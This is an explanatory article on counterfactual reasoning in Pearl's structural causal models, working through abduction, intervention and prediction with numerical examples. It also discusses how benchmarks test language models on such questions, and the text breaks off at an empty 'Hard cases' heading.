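# How language models fail at counterfactual questions, step by step: abduction, intervention and prediction in structural causal models

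## Structural causal models and the three kinds of causal question

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in an observed case if one thing had been different, for example whether a patient who took a drug would have recovered without it. Lawyers, doctors and engineers ask such questions to find out what caused something, and people now also ask them of language models. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave these questions a precise mathematical meaning using structural causal models (SCMs). An SCM lists the variables in a situation and gives an equation for how each one comes about. Answering a counterfactual question with an SCM takes three steps: infer the hidden circumstances of the case, change the one thing, and work out the consequences. Someone who finds a wrong answer can therefore often tell which step went wrong.

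Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat a textbook example. Someone offers a player $10,000 for predicting a coin flip correctly. The player guesses heads and loses. How much better off would the player have been with a guess of tails? The answer is $10,000. Heads lost, so the coin must have landed tails, and the guess has no influence on the coin. A tempting mistake is to reply that the guess makes no difference because a fair coin is equally likely to land either way. That would be right about a future flip, but it ignores that the loss shows how this coin landed.

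### What a structural causal model contains

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define an SCM as a list of four things, ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩:

- U is the set of hidden variables, whose values depend on factors outside the model. The formal literature calls them exogenous or background variables.
- V is the set of variables that the model does explain, the endogenous variables.
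- F holds one function for each variable in V. The function for V_i takes the values of some other variables in V (the "parents" of V_i) and of some hidden variables, and returns the value of V_i. In symbols, v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i).
- P(U) is a probability distribution over the hidden variables.

In the coin game, the side the coin lands on is a hidden variable, and P(U) assigns each side a probability of one half. V contains the guess and the winnings. The equation for the winnings sets them to $10,000 if the guess matches the coin and to zero otherwise. The guess has its own equation, which includes a second hidden variable for the player's thinking.

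The arrow in the formula marks an assignment, so the formula cannot be rearranged like ordinary algebra. In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*, Pearl treats each equation as the process by which nature sets one value, and he uses a market as an example. One equation describes how much consumers buy at a given price. Another describes how manufacturers set the price based on demand and wages. If a government fixes the price at p0, "price = p0" replaces the manufacturers' equation, while the consumers' equation stays the same. An economist who writes both equations with quantity on the left-hand side cannot tell which one the price control replaces.

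Every SCM has a graph, with an arrow to each variable from each of its parents. Bareinboim and colleagues assume that the arrows never form a loop (the market above contains one, since price and quantity depend on each other). Without loops, a setting u of the hidden variables determines the value of every other variable, and all the uncertainty comes from P(U). Often u stands for one individual, such as a patient or a customer. Pearl prefers deterministic mechanisms with uncertain hidden variables to mechanisms that are themselves random, partly because a phrase like "the probability that B occurred because of A" has no definition in a purely random model. He traces this view to Laplace.

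The do-operator represents an intervention from outside the model. To compute the effect of do(X=x), we replace the equation for X with X ← x and leave the other equations and P(U) unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice to show how this differs from observation. The dice are the hidden variables, X is their sum and Y is their difference. If we observe that the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is certain to be 0. If somebody instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, which is do(X=2), the dice are as random as before and the difference is 0 with probability 1/6.

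Y_x(u) is the value that Y takes for an individual u in the altered model. Bareinboim and colleagues call it the potential response of Y.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds and ranks them by how much knowledge an answer requires. *The Book of Why* (Pearl and Mackenzie, 2018) calls this ranking the ladder of causation.

| Rung | Activity | Formula | Typical question |
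|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seeing | P(y \| x) | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? |
| 2 | Doing | P(y \| do(x)) | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? |
| 3 | Imagining | P(y_x \| x', y') | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

The formula on rung 1 is an ordinary conditional probability, how often Y equals y among cases in which X equals x. The formula on rung 2 is the probability that Y equals y once someone has set X to x. In the formula on rung 3, the part after the bar is the factual observation that X was x' and Y was y'. The part before the bar, y_x, means that Y would have had the value y had X been x. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) uses the example of Joe, who has two years of college and a certain salary. For Joe, the formula gives the probability that he would earn some other salary had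 he finished his degree.

Pearl and Mackenzie illustrate the three rungs of the ladder with a shop. The rung 1 question is how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy dental floss as well, which the shop can answer from its sales records. The rung 2 question is what will happen to floss sales if the shop doubles the price of toothpaste. Records from weeks when toothpaste was expensive may be misleading, because a shortage may have raised prices in every other shop too, and customers behave differently when they have nowhere cheaper to go. The rung 3 question is whether a customer who bought toothpaste at the current price would still have bought it at double the price. The shop cannot test this directly, because it cannot go back and charge the same person more for the same purchase.

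*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the upper two rungs by direction in time, with interventional questions (rung 2) typically looking ahead and counterfactual questions (rung 3) looking back at events that have already occurred. This is a good rule of thumb, but formally, rung 3 differs in that the factual observation and the hypothetical change concern the same individual and may contradict each other.

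Pearl says he encountered the ladder in the 1990s, before it had that name, while writing *Causality* (2000; second edition 2009). The book's opening chapter already presents predictions, interventions and counterfactuals as a hierarchy, with a garden sprinkler as the example. The prediction question is whether the pavement would be slippery if we find the sprinkler off. The intervention question is whether it would be slippery if we make sure that the sprinkler is off. The counterfactual question is whether it would have been slippery had the sprinkler been off, given that the sprinkler is in fact on and the pavement is not slippery. Pearl claims that a model good enough to answer questions on a higher rung can also answer those on the lower ones, but that information from a lower rung does not in general settle questions on a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues state and prove the latter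 as a theorem.

### One population on all three rungs

Suppose there is a drug for an illness from which a patient either recovers or does not. Patients come in four types, and a patient's type determines whether they recover with the drug and whether they recover without it. Doctors do not know a patient's type, but they notice characteristics correlated with it, so some types get the drug more often than others.

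| Type: the patient recovers... | Share of patients | Chance of getting the drug | Share with this type and the drug | Share with this type and no drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either way | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| only with the drug | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| only without the drug | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| never | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The SCM for this example has two variables in V: X, which is 1 if the patient gets the drug, and Y, which is 1 if the patient recovers. The hidden variables are the patient's type and a random number between 0 and 1. The equation for X sets X to 1 if the random number is below that type's chance of getting the drug. The equation for Y sets Y to 1 or 0 based on the type and X. The graph has an arrow from X to Y, and the hidden type influences both.

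Four types of patient are enough for any illness and drug where treatment and outcome are both yes-or-no, however complicated the biology, because two possible treatments with two possible outcomes each allow only four patterns. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013) generalises these types as response-function variables. Such a variable summarises all the hidden influences on one variable, and it has the same value in the actual world and the imagined one. For example, a patient who recovers only with the drug is still that type of patient when we imagine them not taking it.

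All three rungs can now answer some version of "what about recovery without the drug?"

*Seeing.* What fraction of the patients who did not get the drug recovered? Half of all patients did not get it. The untreated patients who got better were those who recover either way (0.04 of all patients) and those who recover only without the drug (0.10 of all patients). So P(Y=1 | X=0) = (0.04 + 0.10) / 0.50 = 0.28.

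What fraction of patients would recover if the doctors gave the drug to nobody? This is a question about *doing*, so we replace the equation for X with X ← 0. The types keep their shares in the whole population, and the same two types recover, so P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.40.

*Imagining.* A particular patient got the drug and recovered. What is the chance that this patient would have recovered without it? The patient's type must be either "either way" (0.16 of all patients) or "only with the drug" (0.20), which together make up 0.36 of all patients. Only the "either way" type recovers without the drug, so P(Y_0=1 | X=1, Y=1) = 0.16 / 0.36 = 0.444.

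The last calculation assumes that if X already equals x, setting X to x changes nothing. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) calls this the consistency condition. Without it, we could not infer from the patient's recovery after getting the drug that the patient recovers under do(X=1), and we could not rule out the other two types.

The three numbers differ because they average over three different mixes of types. The untreated patients are sicker as a group, since the doctors tended to treat those who recover anyway and pass over those who never recover. Only 8% of the untreated group recover either way, against 20% of all patients, which is why 0.28 is lower than 0.40. Without the drug, (0.16 + 0.10) / 0.50 = 0.52 of the treated patients would have recovered, a higher rate than in the untreated group. The two groups are the same size, so the rate for all patients without the drug is the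 average of 0.52 and 0.28, which is 0.40.

The recovery itself also contributes to the gap between 0.40 and 0.444. Suppose the doctors had assigned the drug by tossing a coin, so that every type had the same chance of getting it. Seeing and doing would then both give 0.40, but the counterfactual answer would still differ, because the recovery is evidence about the patient's type. A patient who recovered with the drug is either among the 0.2 who recover anyway or among the 0.4 who need the drug, so the chance that they would have recovered without it is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third.

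Changing the factual observation shows the same thing. A patient who got the drug and did *not* recover must be of type "only without the drug" (0.10) or "never" (0.04), so the chance that this patient would have recovered without the drug rises to 0.10 / 0.14, or 0.714. Someone who answers 0.40 for both patients has made the same mistake as in the coin game, by answering a question about patients in general.

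The probability that the drug was necessary for this patient's recovery is 1 − 0.444 = 0.556. Wang and colleagues list the probability of necessity among the standard counterfactual quantities. Pearl connects this kind of reasoning with civil courts, which ask whether, more likely than not, the injury would not have happened without the defendant's action.

Moving between rungs can reverse a conclusion as well as change a number. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With a drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors see only whether a patient has high blood pressure, which occurs in 95% of resistant patients and in no one else. They prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of those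 without it.

The drug does harm on average: 25% of patients would survive if everyone took it, and 40% would if nobody did. Yet 74% of the patients who take it survive, against 32% of those who do not. The answers to rung 3 questions show that both can be true because the doctors were good at choosing who should have the drug. Of the patients who went without it and died, only about 2% would have lived with it, while about 89% of those who went without it and survived would have died with it.

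### Potential outcomes

Statisticians had a notation for what would happen under each treatment long before the ladder of causation. Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended them to observational studies in 1974. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. Both are possible before treatment, but afterwards one has been observed and the other is counterfactual. No one can observe both for the same patient, so part of the data is always missing. Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986.

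The four types above are the four possible pairs of Y(1) and Y(0). The drug's average effect, the average of Y(1) − Y(0), is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 and belongs to rung 2. The 0.444 belongs to rung 3 because it depends on how often the two outcomes occur together in the same person. Wang and colleagues note that even data from a randomised trial cannot recover this dependence.

Pearl's symbol Y_x(u) comes from this tradition, as Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge, and it means much the same as Rubin's Y(x) for the individual u. Rubin's framework starts from potential outcomes and states assumptions about them directly, whereas Pearl starts from equations and derives the potential outcomes from them. In a blog post, *On the First Law of Causal Inference* (2014), Pearl calls this derivation (replace the equation for X, then solve for Y) the foundation of the whole subject, including Rubin's framework.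 He compares using potential outcomes without equations to teaching derivatives as pure symbol manipulation, without slopes, so that students miss where the rules come from.

*Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) proves when the two frameworks agree. Some SCM reproduces the counterfactual probabilities of a Rubin model exactly when the Rubin model can be extended to cover every possible intervention while obeying two rules, composition and reversibility. Under composition, forcing a variable to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing else. Under reversibility, if holding Z at z makes Y equal y, and holding Y at y makes Z equal z, then Y also equals y when neither is held. Rubin models may break these rules, so they are more general than SCMs. But the paper also proves that every Rubin model can be obtained from one that obeys the rules by merging detailed variables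 into coarser ones. For one drug and one outcome, as in the patient example, both notations give the same numbers.

A more radical objection is to rung 3 as a whole. Pearl cites the statistician Philip Dawid as someone who would limit statistics to questions that a direct test can answer. Pearl replies that counterfactual claims have testable consequences, and the four types help illustrate his argument. If half the patients given a drug in a randomised trial die, and half of those not given it also die, then the shares of "only with the drug" and "only without the drug" must be equal. If each of these shares is s, the shares of "either way" and "never" must both be ½ − s.

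Of the patients who took the drug and died, a fraction s / ½ = 2s would have lived without it. We can't test this directly, because those patients are dead. But 2s is also the fraction of untreated survivors who would die if they took the drug, and those patients can still be tested. So anyone who claims a value for the first fraction is also making a prediction about the second. This assumes that a patient responds to the drug later as he or she would have responded at first. Someone who shares Dawid's doubts can reject this assumption, but it is a claim about patients that can be true or false.

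### Putting such a question to a language model

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Companies then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Given a prompt, it produces an answer piece by piece, and many recent models first write a long reasoning trace, the intermediate text in which they work towards the answer. Language models have no SCM built in, so they answer counterfactual questions using what they learned in training and what the prompt contains.

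A tester can put the patient question to a language model in two ways. One is to write the whole SCM into the prompt (the four types, their shares and their chances of getting the drug) and then ask about the patient who took it and recovered. The only correct answer is 0.444, so the tester can simply compare the language model's answer with it. The other is to ask as people ordinarily do: "I took an aspirin and my headache went away; would it have gone anyway?" This prompt contains no equations, so the language model has to rely on its stored knowledge of how headaches and aspirin work, and the tester has to decide which SCM the question assumes before calling any answer wrong.

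Researchers who build such tests use SCMs from Pearl's theory to determine the correct answers. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), for instance, adopts the definition of an SCM given above, with its hidden variables, functions and graph. When a language model answers 0.444, its output agrees with the calculation, but researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether anything inside the network corresponds to patient types and equations.

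## Abduction, intervention and prediction as a procedure

The patient calculation discarded the types that did not fit what had happened, then worked out what the remaining types would do without the drug. Chapter 7 of Pearl's *Causality* turns this into a procedure for any SCM, and Pearl's *Reasoning with Cause and Effect* (1999) states it as a theorem. The procedure needs a complete SCM, some evidence e about the actual case, and a hypothetical change X=x. Three steps then give the probability that Y would have been y:

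1. Abduction: update the probabilities of the hidden variables from P(u) to P(u | e).
2. Intervention: replace the equation for X with X ← x and keep every other equation.
3. Prediction: in the changed model, with P(u | e) as the distribution of the hidden variables, compute the probability that Y equals y.

As a single formula:

P(Y_x = y | e) = ∫ 1[Y_x(u) = y] dP(u | e)

The term 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Abduction gives P(u | e), the intervention gives the equations that determine Y_x(u), and prediction is the integration. If the hidden variables have finitely many settings, the integral is the sum of P(u | e) over every setting u for which Y equals y in the changed model. For a numerical outcome such as a salary, the expected value is the same integral with Y_x(u) in place of 1[...].

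Abduction is simple in principle, because each setting u of the hidden variables determines everything else in the model and so either reproduces the evidence e or contradicts it. Settings that contradict the evidence get probability zero, and the probabilities of the rest are divided by P(e) so that they add up to 1. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) describes the steps in terms of time: abduction explains the past, the intervention changes the course of history as little as possible, and prediction works out the future from there.

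For the patient who took the drug and recovered, abduction leaves two of the four types, "either way" with probability 0.444 and "only with the drug" with probability 0.556. The intervention replaces the equation for X with X ← 0. Without the drug, only the "either way" type recovers, so the predicted probability of recovery is 0.444. Abduction also updates the distribution of the random number that helped decide who got the drug, but this doesn't affect the prediction because that number appears only in the equation the intervention replaces.

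We have to condition on the evidence in the original model. In the changed model nobody takes the drug, so the observation X=1 has probability zero and we cannot condition on it. Conditioning the changed model on the recovery alone (Y=1) does not help either, because that assumes the patient recovers without the drug, which is what we want to determine.

### When several hidden values fit the evidence

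A short program shows the procedure at work when abduction cannot settle on one answer. The program takes a number x, draws a whole number r from 2 to 8 with equal probability, and keeps r hidden. If x is above 15, it computes x + r when r is below 5 and x × r otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it computes r − x. It returns the result modulo 6, which is the remainder after dividing by 6. (Remainders here are never negative, as in the programming language Python, so −8 modulo 6 is 4.)

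Someone ran the program with x = 20 and got 4. What would it have returned had x been 10?

| r | Output for x = 20 | Output for x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 → 4 | −8 → 4 |
| 3 | 23 → 5 | −7 → 5 |
| 4 | 24 → 0 | −6 → 0 |
| 5 | 100 → 4 | −5 → 1 |
| 6 | 120 → 0 | −4 → 2 |
| 7 | 140 → 2 | −3 → 3 |
| 8 | 160 → 4 | −2 → 4 |

Abduction uses the middle column. Only r = 2, 5 and 8 give an output of 4, and since all values of r were initially equally likely, each of these now has probability 1/3. The intervention sets x to 10. Prediction then uses the last column for these three values of r, which gives outputs of 4, 1 and 4. So the output would have been 4 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3.

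Without abduction, all seven values of r remain possible, so the prediction is a remainder of 4 with probability 2/7 and each of the other five with probability 1/7. This is correct for a new run with x = 10, but the counterfactual answer also depends on what the first run returned. Had the first run returned 5, r would have been 3 and the counterfactual answer would have been 5 for certain. Had it returned 2, r would have been 7 and the answer 3. Had it returned 0, r would have been 4 or 6 and the answer 0 or 2. Averaging the counterfactual answers over all possible first outputs, weighted by how often each output occurs, gives exactly the same probabilities as for a new run.

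The program is adapted from *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models on generated code of this kind. Some of its programs include a modulo so that several hidden values fit the same observation, as often happens outside a computer. Without the modulo, the seven values of r would produce seven different outputs for x = 20, from 22 to 160, and a single observation would reveal r. The paper scores an answer against the full set of possible outputs, which here is {1, 4}. The set leaves out the weights of 2/3 and 1/3, but it shows whether the reasoner considered every value of r that fits.

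### Why the hidden variables stay the same

In the program, carrying r over into the imagined case means reusing the random seed, the starting number for the random-number generator. Functions like the one that Vashishtha and colleagues print set this seed before they draw r, so two calls with the same seed give the same r, whatever x is. Someone who knows the seed of the first run can call the program again with x = 10 and see what would have happened. A call with a new seed draws a new r, which makes it a new run. Doctors have nothing like a seed for a patient, so they have to infer the hidden circumstances.

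The hidden variables keep their original values for two reasons. First, factors outside the model determine them, so changing X cannot change them. Second, "had x been 10" refers to that particular run, with whatever r it had. If r were allowed to vary, the question would be about some other run.

Pearl illustrates this with Ohm's law, by which voltage equals current times resistance. Suppose an engineer measures 2 amperes and 10 volts, so the resistance is 5 ohms. Had the current been 3 amperes, the voltage would have been 15 volts. The engineer does not need to specify the temperature or the equipment, because the counterfactual refers to whatever conditions held in the laboratory at that moment. But the engineer has to recompute the voltage, because it is a consequence of the current, and holding it at 10 volts would make the question pointless.

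A counterfactual is useful for prediction only to the extent that the hidden circumstances stay the same. A resistor keeps its resistance, so a counterfactual about its voltage also works as a forecast that a current of 3 amperes tomorrow will produce 15 volts. Pearl contrasts this with betting on a coin, where each toss is independent, so knowing what would have won the last bet doesn't help with the next.

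Keeping the circumstances fixed and changing an equation is a convention, as *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) points out. In its example, X equals a hidden number U_X, Y equals X + U_Y, and Z equals X + Y + U_Z. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so abduction gives U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1 with certainty. To find what Z would have been had Y been 3, the standard procedure replaces the equation for Y with Y ← 3, leaves X at 1, and gets Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

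We could instead keep all the equations and suppose that Y was 3 because X had been 2. Then Z would have been 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. Philosophers call this backtracking, because we reason from the hypothetical change back to a different past. Pearl's definition rules it out, because a change to Y affects only variables downstream of Y. This suits questions such as whether a drug caused a recovery, where we want to hold the patient's constitution fixed.

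### How evidence links independent hidden variables

Independent hidden variables can become dependent once we observe something that both of them influence. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, gives an example in which a fire needs both oxygen and a struck match. Suppose that one fair coin determines whether a room contains oxygen and another determines whether someone strikes a match. Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. If we learn that there was no fire, we can exclude only the combination of oxygen and a struck match, and the other three each have probability 1/3.

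In a room without a fire, the coins are no longer independent. If the room has oxygen, nobody struck a match there, and if it has none, somebody struck a match with probability 1/2. The probability of oxygen has also fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, so a match would have started a fire in this room with probability 1/3. But an experimenter who strikes matches in randomly chosen rooms will see a fire half the time.

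The answer depends on exactly what we observed. If we know that there was no fire and that nobody struck a match, the missing match fully explains the missing fire, so we learn nothing about the oxygen from the lack of fire and the answer goes back up to 1/2. (Pearl calls the 1/3 the probability of sufficiency, but his definition of that quantity also conditions on the unstruck match, which gives 1/2 here.) The answer also depends on how the hidden variables were originally related. If a single coin decides both the oxygen and the match, the experimenter still sees a fire half the time, but a room without a fire must lack both, so a match would certainly not have started a fire there.

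*Explaining away*, a lecture slide from the University of Toronto, names this pattern and illustrates it with a house that suddenly jumps. Either an earthquake or a truck hitting the house could have caused the jump. The two are independent, but once we know that the house jumped, learning that there was an earthquake makes a truck less likely.

A reasoner who forgets the link can get the wrong answer even after updating each hidden variable correctly. Pearl's standard example is a firing squad. If the court orders an execution, the captain signals and riflemen A and B both shoot. Rifleman A may also shoot out of nervousness. The prisoner dies if either man shoots. Pearl leaves the probabilities as symbols, p for a court order and q for nervousness, and assumes that the two are independent. Let p be 0.5 and q be 0.1. The prisoner is dead, so at least one of the two must have happened:

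| Court order | A is nervous | Probability before | Probability given the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.05 | 1/11 |
| yes | no | 0.45 | 9/11 |
| no | yes | 0.05 | 1/11 |
| no | no | 0.45 | 0 |

Had A not shot, the prisoner would be alive only if the court had given no order, which has probability (1 − p)q / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)) = 1/11. If B had not shot instead, the prisoner would certainly still be dead, because either the order or the nervousness would have made A shoot.

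Someone who keeps only the separate probabilities, 10/11 for an order and 2/11 for nervousness, and treats them as independent will get the wrong answer. They will calculate the probability of neither an order nor nervousness as 1/11 × 9/11, about 0.07, and conclude that the prisoner had a 7% chance of living. But that combination is impossible, because the prisoner is dead.

### The twin network

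Keeping track of such links can take a lot of memory. Twenty independent yes-or-no hidden variables need twenty probabilities, but once evidence links them, a full description can need one for each combination, or about a million. Pearl identifies this as a major practical difficulty with carrying out the three steps literally. In 1994 he and Alexander Balke proposed the twin network, which avoids it by answering the counterfactual question without writing down P(u | e).

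The twin network for the firing squad extends the graph of the SCM, which has a node for each variable. It has two copies of every variable that the model explains, so there are two captains, two of each rifleman and two prisoners. One set belongs to the actual world and the other to the imagined one. The court order and the nervousness each have a single node with arrows into both worlds, because the hidden circumstances are the same in both.

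Next, we delete the arrows into the imagined rifleman A and set him not to shoot. Finally, we enter the evidence that the actual prisoner is dead and compute the probability that the imagined prisoner is alive. This is an ordinary conditional probability, a rung 1 calculation on a larger graph. The evidence changes the probabilities of the order and the nervousness, and these change the probability that the imagined prisoner is alive. Standard algorithms for such graphs make both updates in one pass.

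The network for the program is even smaller, with one node for r, two for x and two for the output. We set the actual x to 20 and the actual output to 4, set the imagined x to 10, and read off the imagined output.

Pearl does the same with logic when no probabilities are involved. He writes the equations of the actual and imagined worlds side by side and marks the imagined variables with a star. The court order has no star, because both worlds share it. From the fact that the prisoner is dead (D), ordinary deduction shows that he would still be dead had A not shot (D*), as long as A never shoots out of nervousness. The counterfactual functions in bnlearn, a package for the statistical language R, also work on a twin network, as described in its documentation, *Interventions and counterfactuals*.

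### How hard the computation is

A twin network has nearly twice as many nodes as the original graph and more connections between them, so it should take more computation. Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022), in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*, proved a limit on how much more. Their result covers algorithms that remove a graph's variables one at a time, each time building a table over the variable and its current neighbours. The largest table mostly determines the running time, and its size depends on how densely connected the graph is. Treewidth, w, measures this density. Under the best order of removal, the largest table covers w + 1 variables, so the running time is at most proportional to n · exp(w), where n is the number of variables.

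Han and colleagues take any order for removing variables from the original graph and, in the twin network, remove each variable's copy right after the variable itself. They show that each table then covers at most the variables it covered before plus their copies. A table over w + 1 variables therefore grows to at most 2(w + 1) variables, so the treewidth of the twin network is at most 2w + 1.

For yes-or-no variables and w = 10, the largest table grows from 2^11 = 2,048 entries to at most 2^22, which is about 4.2 million, or 2,048 squared. A counterfactual question therefore takes at most roughly the square of the computation needed for a question on a lower rung. If questions about seeing and doing are feasible in a model, counterfactual questions are too, although squaring the computation can still be a large increase in practice. On randomly generated SCMs, Han and colleagues found that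 the average gap can be smaller than in this worst case.

The result applies directly to a fully specified SCM, one with every equation and the whole distribution P(U). Han and colleagues add that it can sometimes be used with a partly specified SCM supplemented by data. A causal Bayesian network has the same arrows as a full SCM but contains less information, because it gives each variable a table of probabilities instead of an equation with a hidden input. These tables are enough for questions about seeing and doing but not for counterfactual questions, because different equations can produce the same table.

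Suppose a hidden fair coin U is 0 or 1. In one SCM, Y equals U. In another, Y is 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they match. In both, Y is 1 half the time whatever X is, so their probability tables for Y given X are identical. Suppose we observe X = 1 and Y = 1. If X had been 0, Y would still have been 1 in the first SCM, but 0 in the second.

*Counterfactual Probabilities* gives exact answers only when the probabilities of the mechanisms are available, and upper and lower bounds when only conditional probabilities are. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) reports Sander Beckers's finding that one of Pearl's methods from 2000 for causal Bayesian networks is incorrect. It also notes that the calculation is straightforward in a model with functions.

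### Other routes to the same answer

The twin network gives the same number as the three steps without performing them one after another. The table for the program also departs from the official order by putting prediction before abduction. It lists the outputs for both x = 20 and x = 10 for every r, then drops the rows that do not match the evidence. A computer can do the same by drawing r at random many times, running the program with both inputs each time, and keeping only the runs that returned 4 for x = 20. About two thirds of those runs will return 4 for x = 10.

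Sometimes a reasoner can answer a counterfactual question without inferring the hidden variable. If x had been 26 instead of 20, the program would still have returned 4. Adding 6 to x adds 6 to x + r and 6r to x × r, and neither changes the remainder after dividing by 6. Both 20 and 26 are also above 15. The reasoner can fully justify this answer without working out that r was 2, 5 or 8.

The three steps define the correct answer but don't require a method to work through them in order. Any method must use the evidence to constrain the actual world, apply the change only to the imagined world, and keep the hidden variables the same in both. A reasoning trace may therefore be sound even if it never lists the values of r. A trace that includes all three steps in order may still contain an error in the first, abduction.

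### Two meanings of abduction

The word "abduction" is older than causal models. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used it in the nineteenth century for reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. A doctor who sees an unusual rash and suspects a rare infection is reasoning this way. The hypothesis may be new to the discussion, and the aim is to find one worth testing.

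Pearl's abduction also goes from evidence to explanations, but it takes the possible explanations from the model and assigns each a probability instead of choosing one. In the program, a reasoner who looks for one good explanation might settle on r = 2 and conclude that the output would have been 4, missing the one-in-three chance that it would have been 1.

The difference is clearest when the evidence contradicts the model. No value of r makes the program return 3 for x = 20. If somebody reports that it did, P(e) is zero, so the update would divide by zero and Pearl's procedure has no answer. A person would wonder whether the program has a bug or somebody misread the screen, which is abduction in Peirce's sense.

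Current work on language models uses both meanings of "abduction", sometimes in the same paper. In *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write hypothetical variations on a case. A second model reads these before reconsidering its answer. Their formal definition of an intervention keeps the hidden variables fixed, as Pearl's does, but they use "abduction" to mean comparing rival causal hypotheses about the same evidence.

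In one of their hospital cases, the second model at first put the probability of death at 0.85 because the patient's blood was severely acidic. It then read a note that raised a reversible metabolic problem, rather than ongoing shock, as a possible cause of the acidity, and lowered its estimate to 0.14. The patient survived. This search for a better explanation is closer to Peirce's abduction than to Pearl's. Answering a question that comes without equations, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin, requires Peirce's abduction to arrive at a model of the headache and Pearl's to update that model on what happened.

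## Which hypothetical questions need all three steps

Many questions about what would have happened need no abduction. Researchers who test language models often call a question counterfactual just because it changes a premise. *Better Think Thrice* (2026), for example, contrasts factual questions from a model's training with counterfactual ones in which an intervention alters the premise. Vashishtha and colleagues argue that this loose usage has led researchers to overestimate language models.

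Vashishtha and colleagues list ten works, including an earlier paper by Vashishtha, whose questions they argue skip abduction because there is no hidden information to infer. They concede that many of these works study robustness or bias and were not meant to test causal reasoning, so the list mainly shows how widely the word "counterfactual" is used.

If no variables are hidden, a solver can put in the new value and treat the question as a fresh problem, so the counterfactual question becomes an interventional one. Vashishtha and colleagues give the example of asking what a function with two inputs, r and x, would have returned "if we had set r = 0.4, x = 3". The answer would be the same if nobody had ever run the function, even though the wording suggests hindsight.

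In experiments by Vashishtha and colleagues, language models scored 25 to 40% higher when a problem revealed its hidden variable than when the same problem concealed it. A high score on fully stated questions is therefore a poor guide to how a language model will do when a variable is hidden.

This conclusion does not apply to low scores. GPT-4 did badly on some of the altered tasks on the list, and without special prompting, most language models did little better than guessing on CounterBench, also on the list. Because these tasks require almost no abduction, the low scores are evidence of trouble with intervention or prediction.

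### A test for abduction

Whether a question needs abduction depends on how two formulas compare. The first gives the counterfactual answer and the second the interventional one:

P(Y_x = y | e) = Σ_u 1[Y_x(u) = y] · P(u | e)

P(Y_x = y) = Σ_u 1[Y_x(u) = y] · P(u)

The two calculations differ only in the weights they give the hidden variables, which are P(u | e) after abduction and P(u) before it. Their answers can differ only if three conditions hold.

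A question needs all three steps only if something relevant is hidden. If the question states u, both formulas put all the weight on that value and give the same answer. A single problem can mix known and unknown inputs. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) considers a user who gives an instruction to a system run by a language model and later wonders what a different instruction would have led to. The system has a record of the random numbers behind the language model's choices, so nobody needs to infer them. It has no record of the random influences in the environment, so abduction is needed only for those.

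The observation also has to be evidence about the hidden variable. Suppose doctors decide who gets a drug by blood pressure alone, and we know a patient's blood pressure. Then learning that the patient took the drug gives us no more information about how they would have fared without it, though learning that they recovered would. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) cites the general theorem that, given a set of variables that satisfies the "backdoor condition" (roughly, it accounts for whatever influences both treatment and outcome), the potential outcome is independent of the treatment actually received.

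Finally, the answer has to depend on the hidden variable. If Y_x(u) is the same for every u, changing the weights makes no difference.

Each condition is necessary, but a question can meet all three and still not need abduction. Suppose a program draws r from 1 to 8, the first run reveals only whether r is even, and the new output depends only on whether r is above 4. Half of the even numbers are above 4, and so are half of the odd numbers, so the first run doesn't help predict the new output. A question needs abduction exactly when the two formulas give different results. A tester can check this by deleting the report of what happened and seeing whether the correct answer changes. For the patient who took the drug and recovered, it changes from 0.444 to 0.40.

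The check has to cover the whole distribution of answers, because a single number can agree by accident. In the example from *Backtracking Counterfactuals* with X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, setting Y to 3 gives a counterfactual Z of exactly 3. Without the observation, Z also averages 3, but with a variance of 2. If the observed Z had been 4, the counterfactual Z would have been 5, while the average without the observation would still have been 3. A tester who uses only the original numbers and asks for a best guess cannot tell whether a language model used the observation.

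### Hard cases

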